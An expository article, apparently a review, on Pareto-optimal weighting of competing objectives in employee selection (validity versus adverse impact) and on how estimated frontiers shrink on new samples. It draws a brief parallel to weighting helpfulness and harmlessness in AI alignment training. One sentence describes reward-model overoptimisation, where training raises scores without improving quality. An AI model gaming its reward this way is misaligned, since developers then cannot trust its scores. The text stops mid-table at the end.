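# Pareto-optimal weighting of competing objectives and how it holds up on new samples, in hiring tests and in alignment training

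## Competing objectives in hiring and in alignment training

Pareto-optimal weighting is a way to combine several imperfect measurements when someone has two goals and cannot fully satisfy both. An employer who gives applicants a reasoning test and an interview wants to hire people who will do the job well, and may also want to avoid rejecting most applicants from one group. A company that trains an AI assistant wants its answers to help the user and do no damage. The employer has to decide how much weight to give the interview relative to the reasoning test, and the company has to decide how much to give helpfulness relative to harmlessness. Each goal is an *objective*, a quantity one wants high or low, and the weights determine how well each objective is met.

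Psychologists who study hiring have worked on weighting competing objectives for decades, and for a long time they did it by trying one set of weights after another. In *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007) replaced this trial and error with a procedure that computes the best weights from known test statistics.

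### Hiring: tests, weights and group differences

In this literature, a test is anything that gives an applicant a score. De Corte and colleagues use an example with four tests: a cognitive ability test, a structured interview (every applicant gets the same questions), a conscientiousness questionnaire, and a biodata form, which scores facts about a person's background and experience. The employer multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results to get a *composite*, and hires from the highest composite down.

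The weights can change who gets the job. Suppose Smith scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on cognitive ability, 0.5 above on biodata and average on the rest. Jones scores 1.0 above average on both the interview and conscientiousness, and average on the rest. One set of weights in the 2007 example is 0.28 for cognitive ability, 0.34 for the interview, 0.12 for conscientiousness and 0.26 for biodata, which gives Smith a total score of 0.55 and Jones 0.46. Another set, 0.09, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.31 in the same order, gives Smith 0.29 and Jones 0.60.

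Whether one set is better than another depends first on *validity*, the correlation between a test (or a composite) and later job performance. In the example, the cognitive test and the interview each have a validity of 0.30 for task performance, while biodata has 0.28 and conscientiousness 0.18. With a validity of 0.30, applicants who score one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform 0.30 standard deviations above average in the job. A test with this validity is useful across hundreds of hires, but it predicts any one person's performance poorly.

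The other statistic is the *group difference*, or *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The four tests differ far more on d than on validity. The Black–White difference is 1.00 on the cognitive test, 0.33 on biodata, 0.23 on the interview and 0.09 on conscientiousness. De Corte and colleagues took these figures from an earlier summary of many studies. The same d could result from unequal schooling, the content of the test or a difference in who chose to apply. A group's average also doesn't show how any one member scored. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average even at a d of 1.00.

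Small differences in average scores become large differences in hiring when an employer takes only the top scorers. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer hires, and the *adverse impact ratio* is the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority group's. Suppose an employer uses only the cognitive test and sets a cutoff that 15% of majority applicants pass. With a d of 1.00 and bell-shaped scores, about 2% of minority applicants pass, so the ratio is 0.14. If the employer lowers the cutoff until half the majority applicants pass, the ratio rises to 0.32 with the same d. If the employer uses only the interview, with the 15% cutoff, the ratio is about 0.68.

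In the United States, the usual threshold for this ratio is 0.80, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued jointly by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies (EEOC, 1978). Under this four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting made the pool of minority applicants atypical. When numbers are small, a single decision can change the ratio sharply. If an employer hires 5 of 20 majority applicants and 1 of 5 minority applicants, the ratio is exactly 0.80, but rejecting that one minority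 applicant would have made it zero.

The rule's legal standing weakened in 2026. In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's intent) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations for federal hiring. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so private plaintiffs and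 state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims under it. Hiring researchers use a ratio of 0.80 as a reference point regardless of its legal force.

The guidelines also gave employers a reason to care about weights. When two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the EEOC tells employers to use the one with less adverse impact and to look for alternative ways of using the same tests. De Corte and colleagues count a different weighting as one such way. They point out that how much validity an employer may give up before the procedures are no longer "substantially equally valid" is a value judgement. Some would accept a loss of 1%, others 5% or 10%.

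Validity and diversity do not always conflict. Rupp, Song and Strah (2020), in *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off*, describe the goals of selection as sometimes complementary and sometimes opposed. But choosing how to weight the tests makes some conflict nearly unavoidable. Even if the most valid tests also had the smallest group differences, the weights that maximise validity would almost surely differ from those that minimise d.

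### Alignment training: preferences, rewards and a borderline request

In alignment training, a developer turns a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, into an assistant that behaves as the developer intends. Training usually starts from *preference data*, which people or another AI model produce by reading two responses to the same request and marking the better one. The developer uses these judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores any response, and then adjusts the language model until its responses earn higher scores. The language model in training is called the *policy* because it can be seen as a rule for producing responses. A reward model used to evaluate a policy but not to train it is called a *grader*.

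For most requests, such as one for a lentil soup recipe, the same response is best for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two objectives conflict when a user says they are locked out and asks how to open a common door lock without the key. Full instructions would give a locked-out tenant what they need, but would help a burglar equally well. Refusing would avoid that harm but leave the tenant without help. The assistant could also explain in general terms what a locksmith will do and how to prove residence to one, which would help the tenant somewhat and give a burglar little.

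To train on both objectives at once, a developer can turn the two scores into one number, a step known as *scalarisation*. The usual form is a weighted sum:

total = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

With invented scores for the three responses, the choice of w decides which of them the training rewards most.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 |
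|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| General advice | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.76 | **0.70** | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.82** | 0.55 | 0.28 |

In hiring, the employer weights tests, each of which bears on both objectives, whereas in alignment training the developer weights the objectives themselves, or at least the reward models that represent them.

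### Pareto-optimal choices and the frontier

A choice is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available choice does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. In the 2007 example, three-quarters of the applicants are White and one quarter are Black, and the employer hires 15% of all applicants. The table shows five of the results that different weightings of the four tests can produce. The last column converts each ratio into hires, assuming 1,000 applicants and 150 jobs.

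| Weighting | Average job performance of hires (standard deviations) | Adverse impact ratio | Black hires out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.30 | about 14 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.48 | about 21 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.65 | about 27 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.30 | about 14 |
| E | 0.52 | 0.48 | about 21 |

Nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to pick D or E. Weighting A has the same ratio as D but better performance, and C performs as well as D with a much better ratio. B is likewise a better choice than E. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so the employer has to decide how much performance to give up for more Black hires. Going from A to B lowers performance by 0.04 and adds about seven Black hires. Going from B to C lowers it by another 0.08 and adds about six more.

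The *frontier* is the set of all Pareto-optimal trade-offs, including A, B and C. On a graph with one objective on each axis, it is a curve, and every possible weighting lands on or inside it. An employer can also skip the optimisation and use *fixed weights*, which are set without fitting them to data. The most common choice is *unit weights*, where every test in use counts equally. Fixed weights will often fall inside the frontier, but chance patterns in a sample cannot distort them.

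### Estimated, true and achieved

All of this assumes that the employer knows the validities and the group differences. In practice the employer has only estimates, so it helps to distinguish three things. The *estimated frontier* is computed from the data, or with the graders, used to choose the weights. The *true frontier* is the set of best possible trade-offs in the population or setting of interest. The *achieved trade-off* is the result of using the chosen weights on a new sample or in a new setting. Researchers choose the weights on a *calibration sample* and judge them on new data, called the *validation sample*.

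A small invented case shows how the three come apart, with validity as the only objective to keep the sums short. Suppose two tests each have a true validity of 0.30 and do not correlate with each other. For such tests, with validities r₁ and r₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the validity of the composite is

(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

Equal weights are best and give a validity of 0.42. But the employer has only a calibration sample of 100 employees, in which the two tests' validities happen to be 0.38 and 0.22. Errors of that size are common with 100 people. The weights that look best in this sample favour the test that did better by chance, by 38 to 22. Their estimated validity is 0.44, which is higher than the two tests can actually achieve. With new applicants from the same population, their validity is 0.41, slightly lower than that of equal weights.

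The fall from 0.44 to 0.41 is *shrinkage*, the drop from the estimated value to the achieved one that occurs when weights are fitted to chance features of a sample. Chance affects d in the same way. If the Black and White employees in the sample happen to differ less on the interview than the two groups do in general, weights that favor the interview will produce less diversity than estimated. *Diversity Shrinkage* (Song, Wee and Newman, 2017) examined this loss for Pareto-optimal weights.

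*Shift* is a change in the true frontier itself, because the population, the tests, the prompts or the graders differ. Suppose the employer redesigns the job, and the true validity of one of the two tests drops from 0.30 to 0.20. The best possible composite now reaches only 0.36. An employer who had known the old population perfectly, and had rightly weighted the tests equally, would still see validity drop from 0.42 to 0.35, with no shrinkage. Shrinkage and shift can also occur together. If the weakened test is the one that was overweighted because of the lucky sample, the fitted weights give a validity of 0.32. Three-quarters of the fall from 0.44 to 0.32 then comes from the change in the job, though someone who saw only the total might attribute it all to the small sample. A larger calibration sample reduces shrinkage, but no amount of data on the old job protects against shift.

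Both can happen to a developer. Suppose a team trains ten versions of an assistant with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, compares them on 200 prompts and keeps the one that looks best. Part of that version's lead is probably luck with those prompts, and the lead will tend to shrink on 200 new prompts from the same source. If users then ask medical questions that the prompts never covered, or the team adopts a stricter grader, the available trade-offs themselves change, which is shift. Developers also face *overoptimisation*, in which continued training against a reward model keeps raising the scores but no longer improves the quality they are meant to measure.

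Raw losses are hard to compare across studies because a drop of 0.05 is trivial if the weights can change the outcome by a whole standard deviation, but serious if they can barely change it. *Proportional achievement* measures where a result falls between the worst (0) and best (1) possible in the new setting, with the other objective held equal. In the table, weightings B and E show this range at an adverse impact ratio of 0.48, where average performance can be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.74. If weights from another setting achieved 0.69 at that ratio, their proportional achievement would be (0.69 − 0.52) / (0.74 − 0.52), or 0.77.

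Employers and developers both choose weights using a limited set of measurements, then apply them to people or prompts outside that set. The losses that hiring researchers have measured on new samples might therefore help predict how much of a language model's apparent trade-off will hold up on new prompts. This needs to be tested, since a weighted sum of four test scores is far simpler than a trained language model.

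## Calculating the best trade-offs from known test statistics

An employer with four tests can weight them in infinitely many ways. Even when practitioners looked for good trade-offs by trial and error, they knew that regression weights make the composite predict job performance as well as the tests allow. In 1999 De Corte published a method for finding the weights that give the best-performing hires at a chosen adverse impact ratio, such as 0.80. De Corte and colleagues then worked out how to calculate the whole Pareto frontier, which includes both of these solutions.

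### Inputs and assumptions

The calculation uses the validity of each test, the correlation between each pair of tests, and the group difference on each test and on job performance. It also uses the share of applicants the employer will hire and the share who belong to the minority group. Employers can take the test statistics from a study of their own staff or from published summaries of many studies.

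Someone also has to decide what counts as performance. In the 2007 example, task performance counts three times as much as contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. The validities for that weighted sum are 0.32 for cognitive ability, 0.35 for the interview, 0.22 for conscientiousness and 0.33 for biodata. Most of the tests correlate weakly with each other. Cognitive ability correlates 0.24 with the interview and not at all with conscientiousness, but conscientiousness and biodata correlate 0.51.

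De Corte and colleagues assume that test scores and job performance follow a multivariate normal distribution, so each one, and any weighted sum of them, is bell-shaped. The two groups may have different averages but must have the same spreads and correlations. These assumptions let a computer calculate the adverse impact ratio and expected performance of any weighting from a formula, without simulating thousands of applicants each time.

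They also assume that the employer hires from the top score down, with one cutoff for everybody. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs based on race. De Corte and colleagues argue that their procedure complies because the same weights apply to every applicant and nobody's race affects their score.

### From four tests to one composite

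The earlier formula for a composite's validity holds only for uncorrelated tests. If two tests have a correlation of c and group differences of d₁ and d₂, their weights w and validities r combine as follows:

s = √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂c)

composite validity = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / s

composite d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the composite. Each additional test adds one term to the top line, and s gains a squared term for that test and a cross term for each new pair of tests.

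Dividing by s makes group differences harder to reduce than people expect. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, report that many of their colleagues guess that a test with a d of 1.00 and a test with a d of zero will make a composite with a d of 0.50. If the tests are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the composite's d is 0.71. Averaging the two tests halves the gap between the groups, but it also narrows the spread of scores, because a high score on one test often comes with a middling score on the other, and d is the gap divided by that spread. Adding a third, fourth and fifth test with no group difference lowers d to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. Adding a test with a smaller difference can even raise d. For example, two uncorrelated tests with d of 0.80 and 0.60 make a composite with a d of 0.99.

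With the performance-maximising weights of the 2007 example, the top line for d (cognitive ability first, then the interview, conscientiousness and biodata) is

0.28 × 1.00 + 0.34 × 0.23 + 0.12 × 0.09 + 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.455

and s is 0.648, so the composite d is 0.70. With weights of 0.09, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.31 in the same order, the top line is 0.309 and s is 0.684, so d is 0.45. Validity barely moves between the two, from 0.49 to 0.47. The second set of weights removes more than a third of the group difference for a twentieth of the validity.

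The program calculates the adverse impact ratio from d by finding the cutoff that 15% of all applicants pass. At a d of 0.70, about 18% of White applicants and 5.5% of Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.30. At a d of 0.45, about 17% and 8% pass, a ratio of 0.48. The program calculates expected performance from validity, on a scale where hiring at random would give zero. The top 15% of a bell curve average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying that by a validity of 0.49 gives about 0.77. The 2007 figure is slightly higher, at 0.78, because the two groups also differ in average performance.

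### Normal-boundary intersection

To find the frontier, De Corte and colleagues borrowed a technique called normal-boundary intersection from operations research. It goes like this:

1. Find the weights that maximise expected performance, ignoring diversity. In the example they give a performance of 0.78 and a ratio of 0.30.
2. Find the weights that maximise the ratio, ignoring performance. They put everything on conscientiousness, the test with the smallest group difference, and give 0.35 and 0.87.
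3. Draw a straight line between these two results and mark equally spaced starting points on it. The example has 21 points, counting both ends.
4. From each starting point, move outwards, towards more performance and a higher ratio at once, until no weighting of the tests can reach any further. The weights at that limit are Pareto-optimal.

In the last step, for example, the search for the fifth point starts a fifth of the way along the line, at a performance of 0.69 and a ratio of 0.41. Performance varies by 0.43 between the two ends of the line, and the ratio by 0.57. The furthest point that any weighting can reach is about 11% of each range outwards, at a performance of 0.74 and a ratio of 0.48.

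Each of these searches has limits. The cutoff must yield exactly the planned number of hires. The composite must have a variance of 1, because doubling all the weights would change nobody's rank, so no single set of weights would be the solution. The employer can also rule out negative weights, which would count a valued quality against an applicant. Without this limit, the search for the highest ratio would penalise people for doing well on the cognitive test.

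A simpler approach would be to maximise a weighted sum of the two objectives, with weights of, say, 0.1 and 0.9, then 0.2 and 0.8, and so on. *Normal-Boundary Intersection* (Das and Dennis, 1998), which introduced the technique of that name, proves that the technique's results do not depend on the units of the objectives, which is useful to an employer who measures the quality of hires in dollars. The paper also shows that evenly spaced starting points give evenly spread results, which evenly spaced weights on the objectives do not. With the simpler approach, an employer might get a dozen nearly identical options at one end of the frontier and none in the middle, where the acceptable compromise may well lie.

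### Why the frontier comes before the preferences

Many optimisation methods require the user to state how much each objective matters, or to set a target for each, before they return a single answer. De Corte and colleagues rejected this approach because employers must make difficult, ad hoc decisions before they know what is achievable.

Their own results support this. The point with a ratio of 0.48 is the best choice for an employer who gives diversity a relative importance of 0.24 and performance 0.76. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the employer would have to give diversity 0.62. Probably few managers could say in advance whether their true figure is 0.24 or 0.62, or even what the number means. But they can say whether they would accept a 5% drop in the expected performance of new hires to raise the number of Black hires by half. The program calculates the importance figures afterwards.

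### What the four tests can deliver

The table shows six of the 21 points for the example, in which 25% of applicants are Black and 15% of all applicants are hired. The last column is calculated with the formula for composite d.

| Expected performance | Adverse impact ratio | Cognitive ability | Interview | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Composite d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
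| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.61 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.09 |

The cognitive test loses its weight first because it has by far the largest group difference relative to the validity it adds. Biodata gains a little weight at first but later drops out too, because it overlaps heavily with conscientiousness, which predicts part of the same performance with a much smaller group difference. Only the interview and the conscientiousness questionnaire then remain, and each further gain in diversity requires shifting weight from the interview to the questionnaire, although the questionnaire is the weakest predictor of the four.

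The first gains in minority hiring require a small loss of expected performance, but later gains require larger losses. Moving from the first row to the second lowers expected performance by 5% and raises minority hiring by 51.4%. The share of Black applicants hired rises from about 5.5% to 8.3%. Most of the hires would be the same people either way, since the two composites correlate 0.95. Raising the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers performance by 0.14, more than three times the loss from the first 0.18 increase in the ratio. An employer who insists on 0.80, the four-fifths threshold, gives up 40% of the performance the tests could have delivered. With 1,000 applicants and 150 jobs, that employer would hire about 32 Black applicants instead of 14.

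### "And" or "or"

In *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact*, Potosky, Bobko and Roth (2008) objected that the approach essentially asks organisations to give up some validity "to hopefully achieve some reduction" in adverse impact. They would rather have selection systems that increase validity and reduce adverse impact than a set of trade-offs between the two.

The dispute had begun with a 2005 study in which the same three researchers used regression weights to estimate how much an employer gains by adding other tests to a cognitive test. They concluded that adverse impact often falls only modestly. *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2008) used the same data to examine the rest of the frontier. With 10% of applicants hired, the cognitive test alone has a validity of 0.51 and an adverse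 impact ratio of 0.23. Adding an interview with regression weights raises validity to 0.61 and the ratio to 0.27. But with weights of 0.20 on the cognitive test and 0.80 on the interview, validity is 0.55 and the ratio is 0.43.

That last option improves both objectives for an employer who has been using only the cognitive test, but an employer who already uses both tests with regression weights gives up a tenth of the validity to gain diversity. The rejoinder *Pareto-optimal predictor composite formation* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2008) describes its method as a complement to other ways of reducing adverse impact. The method applies once an employer has decided to combine tests, and a trade-off appears at that stage because validity and diversity are different goals. That seems right, and it is compatible with the objection, since a new test with high validity and a small group difference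 would move the whole frontier outwards, which no reweighting can do.

De Corte and colleagues add that employers routinely give up validity when they use unit weights because they are easy to administer, sort applicants into pass and fail, or shorten tests to save money.

The percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is. If an employer hires a fifth of 500 applicants, 12% of whom belong to the minority group, accepting a 10% loss from maximum validity raises minority hiring by 60% compared with the cognitive test alone, but that means six minority hires instead of four. De Corte and colleagues call such figures "somewhat sobering". They also warn that composites give less weight to cognitive ability, so an employer may end up with people who are slower to learn or to solve problems. If those abilities matter in the job, the measure of performance has to include them, or the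 calculation will ignore their loss.

### Several stages, groups and criteria

The 2007 procedure assumes that every applicant takes every test. Many employers can't afford that, so they screen with some tests and give the rest to those who pass. The order of the tests affects the outcome, sometimes in unexpected ways. Sackett and colleagues compare two ways of hiring a quarter of the applicants, with half of those tested passing each stage. Screening on the interview and conscientiousness first, then on cognitive ability and biodata, gives a ratio of 0.39. Reversing the order, so that the tests with large group differences come first, raises the ratio to 0.45 and barely changes performance (0.69 instead of 0.70). Sackett and colleagues warn against turning this into a rule, because the best order depends on the tests and the applicants.

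*Designing Pareto-optimal selection systems* (De Corte, Sackett and Lievens, 2011) extended the frontier to such cases. Its method covers which tests to use, whether to use them in stages and in what order, how to weight them, which selection rule to use, and how many applicants to keep after each stage.

The earlier methods for calculating frontiers also allowed for only one minority group and one measure of performance at a time. *Designing Pareto-Optimal Selection Systems for Multiple Minority Subgroups and Multiple Criteria* (De Corte, Sackett and Lievens, 2024) removed both limits. With three groups and two measures of performance, for example, the frontier has too many dimensions to draw as a curve, so the method includes ways to view two dimensions at a time.

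### When the inputs are wrong

All of these calculations give expected values, and the result of a single round of hiring can differ widely from them. Sackett and colleagues consider 300 applicants, 60 of them from the minority group, for 30 jobs. Even if the two groups have the same average score, the ratio falls below 0.80 by chance in 24% of such rounds. With a d of 0.50, it reaches 0.80 in about 12% of them.

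Luck of that kind evens out over many rounds, but an error in the inputs doesn't. The procedure treats every validity, correlation and group difference as known, yet published figures for the same type of test disagree. In the 2007 example, d is 1.00 for cognitive ability and 0.33 for biodata. In the 2005 data, the figures are 0.72 and 0.57, partly because researchers had corrected only the 2005 figures for statistical distortions. An employer who adopts the weights from the second row of the table would expect a ratio of 0.48. If the 2005 figures are the true ones, the composite d is 0.56 instead of 0.45, and the ratio is about 0.39. Biodata also gets almost a third of the weight in that row, but De Corte and colleagues found that adding it hardly improves the frontier with the 2005 data.

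The correlations between tests can mislead too. In *A Cautionary Note on the Effects of Range Restriction on Predictor Intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues show that the correlation between two tests can be far from its true value when it is measured among people hired on the sum of the two scores. Someone hired despite a poor score on one test must have done well on the other, so the two tests look less related among current staff than among applicants.

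Sackett and colleagues recommend rerunning the calculation with a range of plausible inputs. Sometimes the result hardly changes. In the 2008 analysis, raising or lowering the correlations among the non-cognitive tests by 0.15 shifted the frontier only slightly. When De Corte and colleagues varied all the test statistics at random in 2007, the optimal weights usually still outperformed inferior ones. But the errors in such an exercise are unrelated to the choice of weights, so it cannot measure shrinkage.

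## Why an estimated frontier looks better than it is

Weights fitted to a sample favour the tests that did well in it by luck. Errors that make a test look more valid than it is therefore count for more in the composite's estimated validity. With weights fixed in advance, the errors of different tests would partly cancel out.

### The weights that win in the sample

Suppose the employer gives performance an importance of a and diversity an importance of 1 − a. Every set of test weights w then has a true score:

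J(w) = a × performance(w) + (1 − a) × diversity(w)

The employer has only an estimate of this score, Ĵ(w), from the calibration sample. Assume the estimate is unbiased, which means that for any weights fixed in advance it averages out to J(w) over many samples. Call the truly best weights b, and the weights that look best in the sample s. Then

average of Ĵ(s) ≥ J(b) ≥ average of J(s)

The left term is the estimated value, the middle term is the true best, and the right term is the achieved value. The first inequality holds because s has the highest estimated score among candidates that include b, so Ĵ(s) is at least as high as Ĵ(b) in every sample. Since b does not depend on the sample, Ĵ(b) averages to J(b). The second inequality holds because no weights have a higher true score than b. Ignoring ties, both gaps are zero only if b is selected in every sample.

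The proof works for any number of objectives and does not require normal distributions. It does require unbiased estimates, and estimates from hiring data are only approximately unbiased. For example, the adverse impact ratio is a nonlinear function of d, so even an unbiased estimate of d gives a slightly biased estimate of the ratio.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one, and they suggest that repeated disappointment may be one reason managers distrust such analyses. Their Bayesian remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to start from a prior belief about how good such projects usually are and move each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further.

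### One objective can escape the loss

The inequality applies to the weighted sum, not to performance or diversity separately. Suppose an employer gives both objectives equal importance, adds them up and compares two weightings. Weighting X has a true performance of 0.60 and a true diversity of 0.40, for a total of 1.00. Weighting Y has 0.50 and 0.48, for a total of 0.98, so X is slightly better. The employer knows all of these figures except Y's diversity, for which the estimate is 0.10 too high in half of all samples and 0.10 too low in the other half. When the estimate is too high, Y's total appears to be 1.08 and the employer picks Y. Otherwise the employer picks X.

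| | Performance | Diversity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, on average | 0.55 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| True best (X) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Achieved, on average | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

The sums follow the order that the inequality requires, but the separate objectives do not. Estimated performance is lower than the performance of the truly best weights and equal to the performance the employer actually gets. Actual diversity is 0.05 below its estimate but still higher than X would have given. The inequality has to hold for a single objective only at the two ends of the frontier, where one objective has all the importance.

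Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found similar unevenness in a linear model that makes predictions for two groups of people. The objectives are the two groups' prediction errors, and a planner tries to minimise their weighted sum. Estimating the model from limited data increases this sum. Even when the increase is small, one group's error can rise while the other's falls, so the planner gets a different compromise from the one intended.

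### More tests, fewer people

The more options there are, the more luck is likely to have raised the winner's estimate. Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry, has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, entirely because of luck. That average rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred. When the true values are further apart, luck changes the winner less often, so the average overestimate is smaller, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to some of their figures confirms.

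More data makes these errors smaller. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of an assistant and scores each on a separate set of 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts. The version with the highest average score will seem about 0.03 better than it is. With 800 prompts each, this overestimate halves.

Test weights vary continuously, so nobody can count the options. The number of tests matters instead. Take k uncorrelated tests, with validity as the only objective, and call the true validity of the best composite R. In a sample of N people, each test's validity has an error of roughly 1/√N. Errors that raise or lower all the validities in proportion leave the relative weights alone, and they average out to zero. That leaves k − 1 independent ways for the errors to tilt the weights away from the best mix. Every such tilt raises the estimated validity and lowers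 the achieved one, by about the same amount:

estimated ≈ R + (k − 1) / (2NR)

achieved ≈ R − (k − 1) / (2NR)

In the invented example that introduced shrinkage, with two tests and 100 people, R is 0.42, and the formulas give the same 0.44 and 0.41 as before. With five tests and the same R, they give 0.47 and 0.38. An employer using five tests would need 400 people to return to 0.44 and 0.41.

Here, quadrupling the data cuts the gap to a quarter, because small errors in the weights barely lower the composite's correlation near a clear optimum. But R is in the denominator, so the gap widens as R falls. When R is close to zero, there is no clear optimum and the approximation is no longer accurate. Noise alone then gives the best-looking composite an estimated correlation of around √(k/N), or about 0.35 for five tests and 40 people.

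### Investors and the three frontiers

In portfolio theory, an investor choosing how much to put into each security faces the same kind of trade-off, between high expected return and low risk. Investors usually measure risk by the standard deviation of returns. Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, also distinguishes the estimated, true and achieved frontiers, but calls the achieved one the "actual" frontier.

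His first example has five securities with true expected returns between 0.6% and 2.2% a month. In 24 months of simulated returns, the third security had an estimated return of 4.2% a month, although its true expected return was 1.4%. The highest-return portfolio on the estimated frontier therefore contained only that security. An investor who bought it would have expected 4.2% a month but earned 1.4% on average, while the best security had a true expected return of 2.2%.

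The low-risk end of the same frontier was nearly right, because risk is much easier to estimate than return. Broadie calculates that an investor needs more than 26 years of monthly data to tell, with 90% probability, which of two typical securities returns 1.5% a month and which returns 1.0%. Less than five years is enough to tell a standard deviation of 7% from one of 6%. An estimated frontier can therefore overstate performance much more at one end than at the other, depending on how precisely the data allow each objective to be estimated.

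Broadie also measured how the gap changes with the amount of data and the number of securities, assuming that the investor can halve the errors in estimated returns. For an investor with a moderate dislike of risk, five securities and 24 months of data, the estimated return exceeded the actual one by 0.66 percentage points a month. The gap fell to 0.17 points with 120 months of data and 0.04 points with 600. With 48 months of data, increasing the number of securities from five to forty raised the gap from 0.39 to 0.88 points.

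He proposes a correction that works for any frontier one can simulate. The investor treats the estimates as the true values, simulates many new samples from them, records how far the estimated frontier exceeds the actual one in those simulations, and subtracts that amount from the original estimate. With 48 months of data, the correction lowers an estimated return of 25.0% a year to 20.3%.

Using a longer record of returns reduces shrinkage but increases shift, because the statistics of the returns can change over time. Broadie tested the returns on five asset classes from 1926 to 1988 and found strong evidence of such changes over periods longer than 30 years.

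Modern portfolios can have more assets than observations. The uncorrected Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) is then infinite within the sample, because some combination of assets seems to carry no risk. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Portfolio Shrinkage*, built portfolios from random selections of 153 investment factors, using returns from 1971 to 2022. As the number of factors grew relative to the number of observations, the Sharpe ratio rose far too high within the sample and collapsed outside it.

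### A shrinkage formula for hiring

Psychologists have long used a formula to correct for overfitting when they fit regression weights, much as statisticians report an adjusted R². *Adverse Impact Reduction and Job Performance Optimization via Pareto-Optimal Weighting* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends this correction to the whole frontier, building on Song's 2018 dissertation. It tests the correction in simulations, along with penalised weights, whose performance should drop less on new samples.

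Their published code, *Pareto-Optimal Shrinkage Formula*, starts with the two ends of the frontier, where only one objective counts and regression corrections make sense. Let N be the number of people in the calibration sample and p the number of tests that have any weight. At the most valid end:

1. Claudy's correction turns the estimated squared validity, R², into an estimate of the true best, ρ²:

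   ρ² = 1 − (N − 4)/(N − p − 1) × (1 − R²) × (1 + 2(1 − R²)/(N − p + 1))

2. Browne's correction turns ρ² into the squared validity that the fitted weights should achieve with new people (the code also trims ρ⁴ slightly):

   achieved R² = ((N − p − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²) / ((N − 2p − 2)ρ² + p)

The code then does the same at the most diverse end, with the correlation between composite score and group in place of validity. Finally, it moves all the other points, keeping each one's relative position between the two ends. If fewer than three tests have weight at an end, the code raises p by 70/(N + p), presumably because the search tried and rejected the other tests.

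The example in the code has a calibration sample of 40 people and five tests. One-sixth of the applicants belong to the minority group and the employer hires 15% of all applicants. At the most valid end, four tests have weight and the estimated validity is 0.78, so R² is 0.608. Claudy's correction lowers this to 0.589, a validity of 0.77, and Browne's lowers it again to 0.554, a validity of 0.74. (Anyone who runs the example exactly as printed will get 0.75, because the code reads the table of weights by column although its authors typed it by row.)

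At the most diverse end of the frontier, one test has all the weight. Its correlation with group is −0.12, and the minus sign means that minority applicants score slightly higher. The squared correlation is 0.014. Claudy's correction lowers it to −0.028, and since a square cannot be negative, the code sets it to zero, which removes the minority group's apparent advantage.

At the middle of the frontier, the estimated validity is 0.51, which is 53% of the way from the lowest value, 0.20, to the highest, 0.78. Correcting the highest value to 0.74 and keeping the same percentage lowers the middle value to 0.49. The group correlation at the middle is −0.02, which is 28% of the way from −0.12 to 0.24. Correcting −0.12 to 0 and again keeping the percentage raises the middle value to 0.07.

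| Point on the frontier | Validity | Group correlation | Adverse impact ratio |
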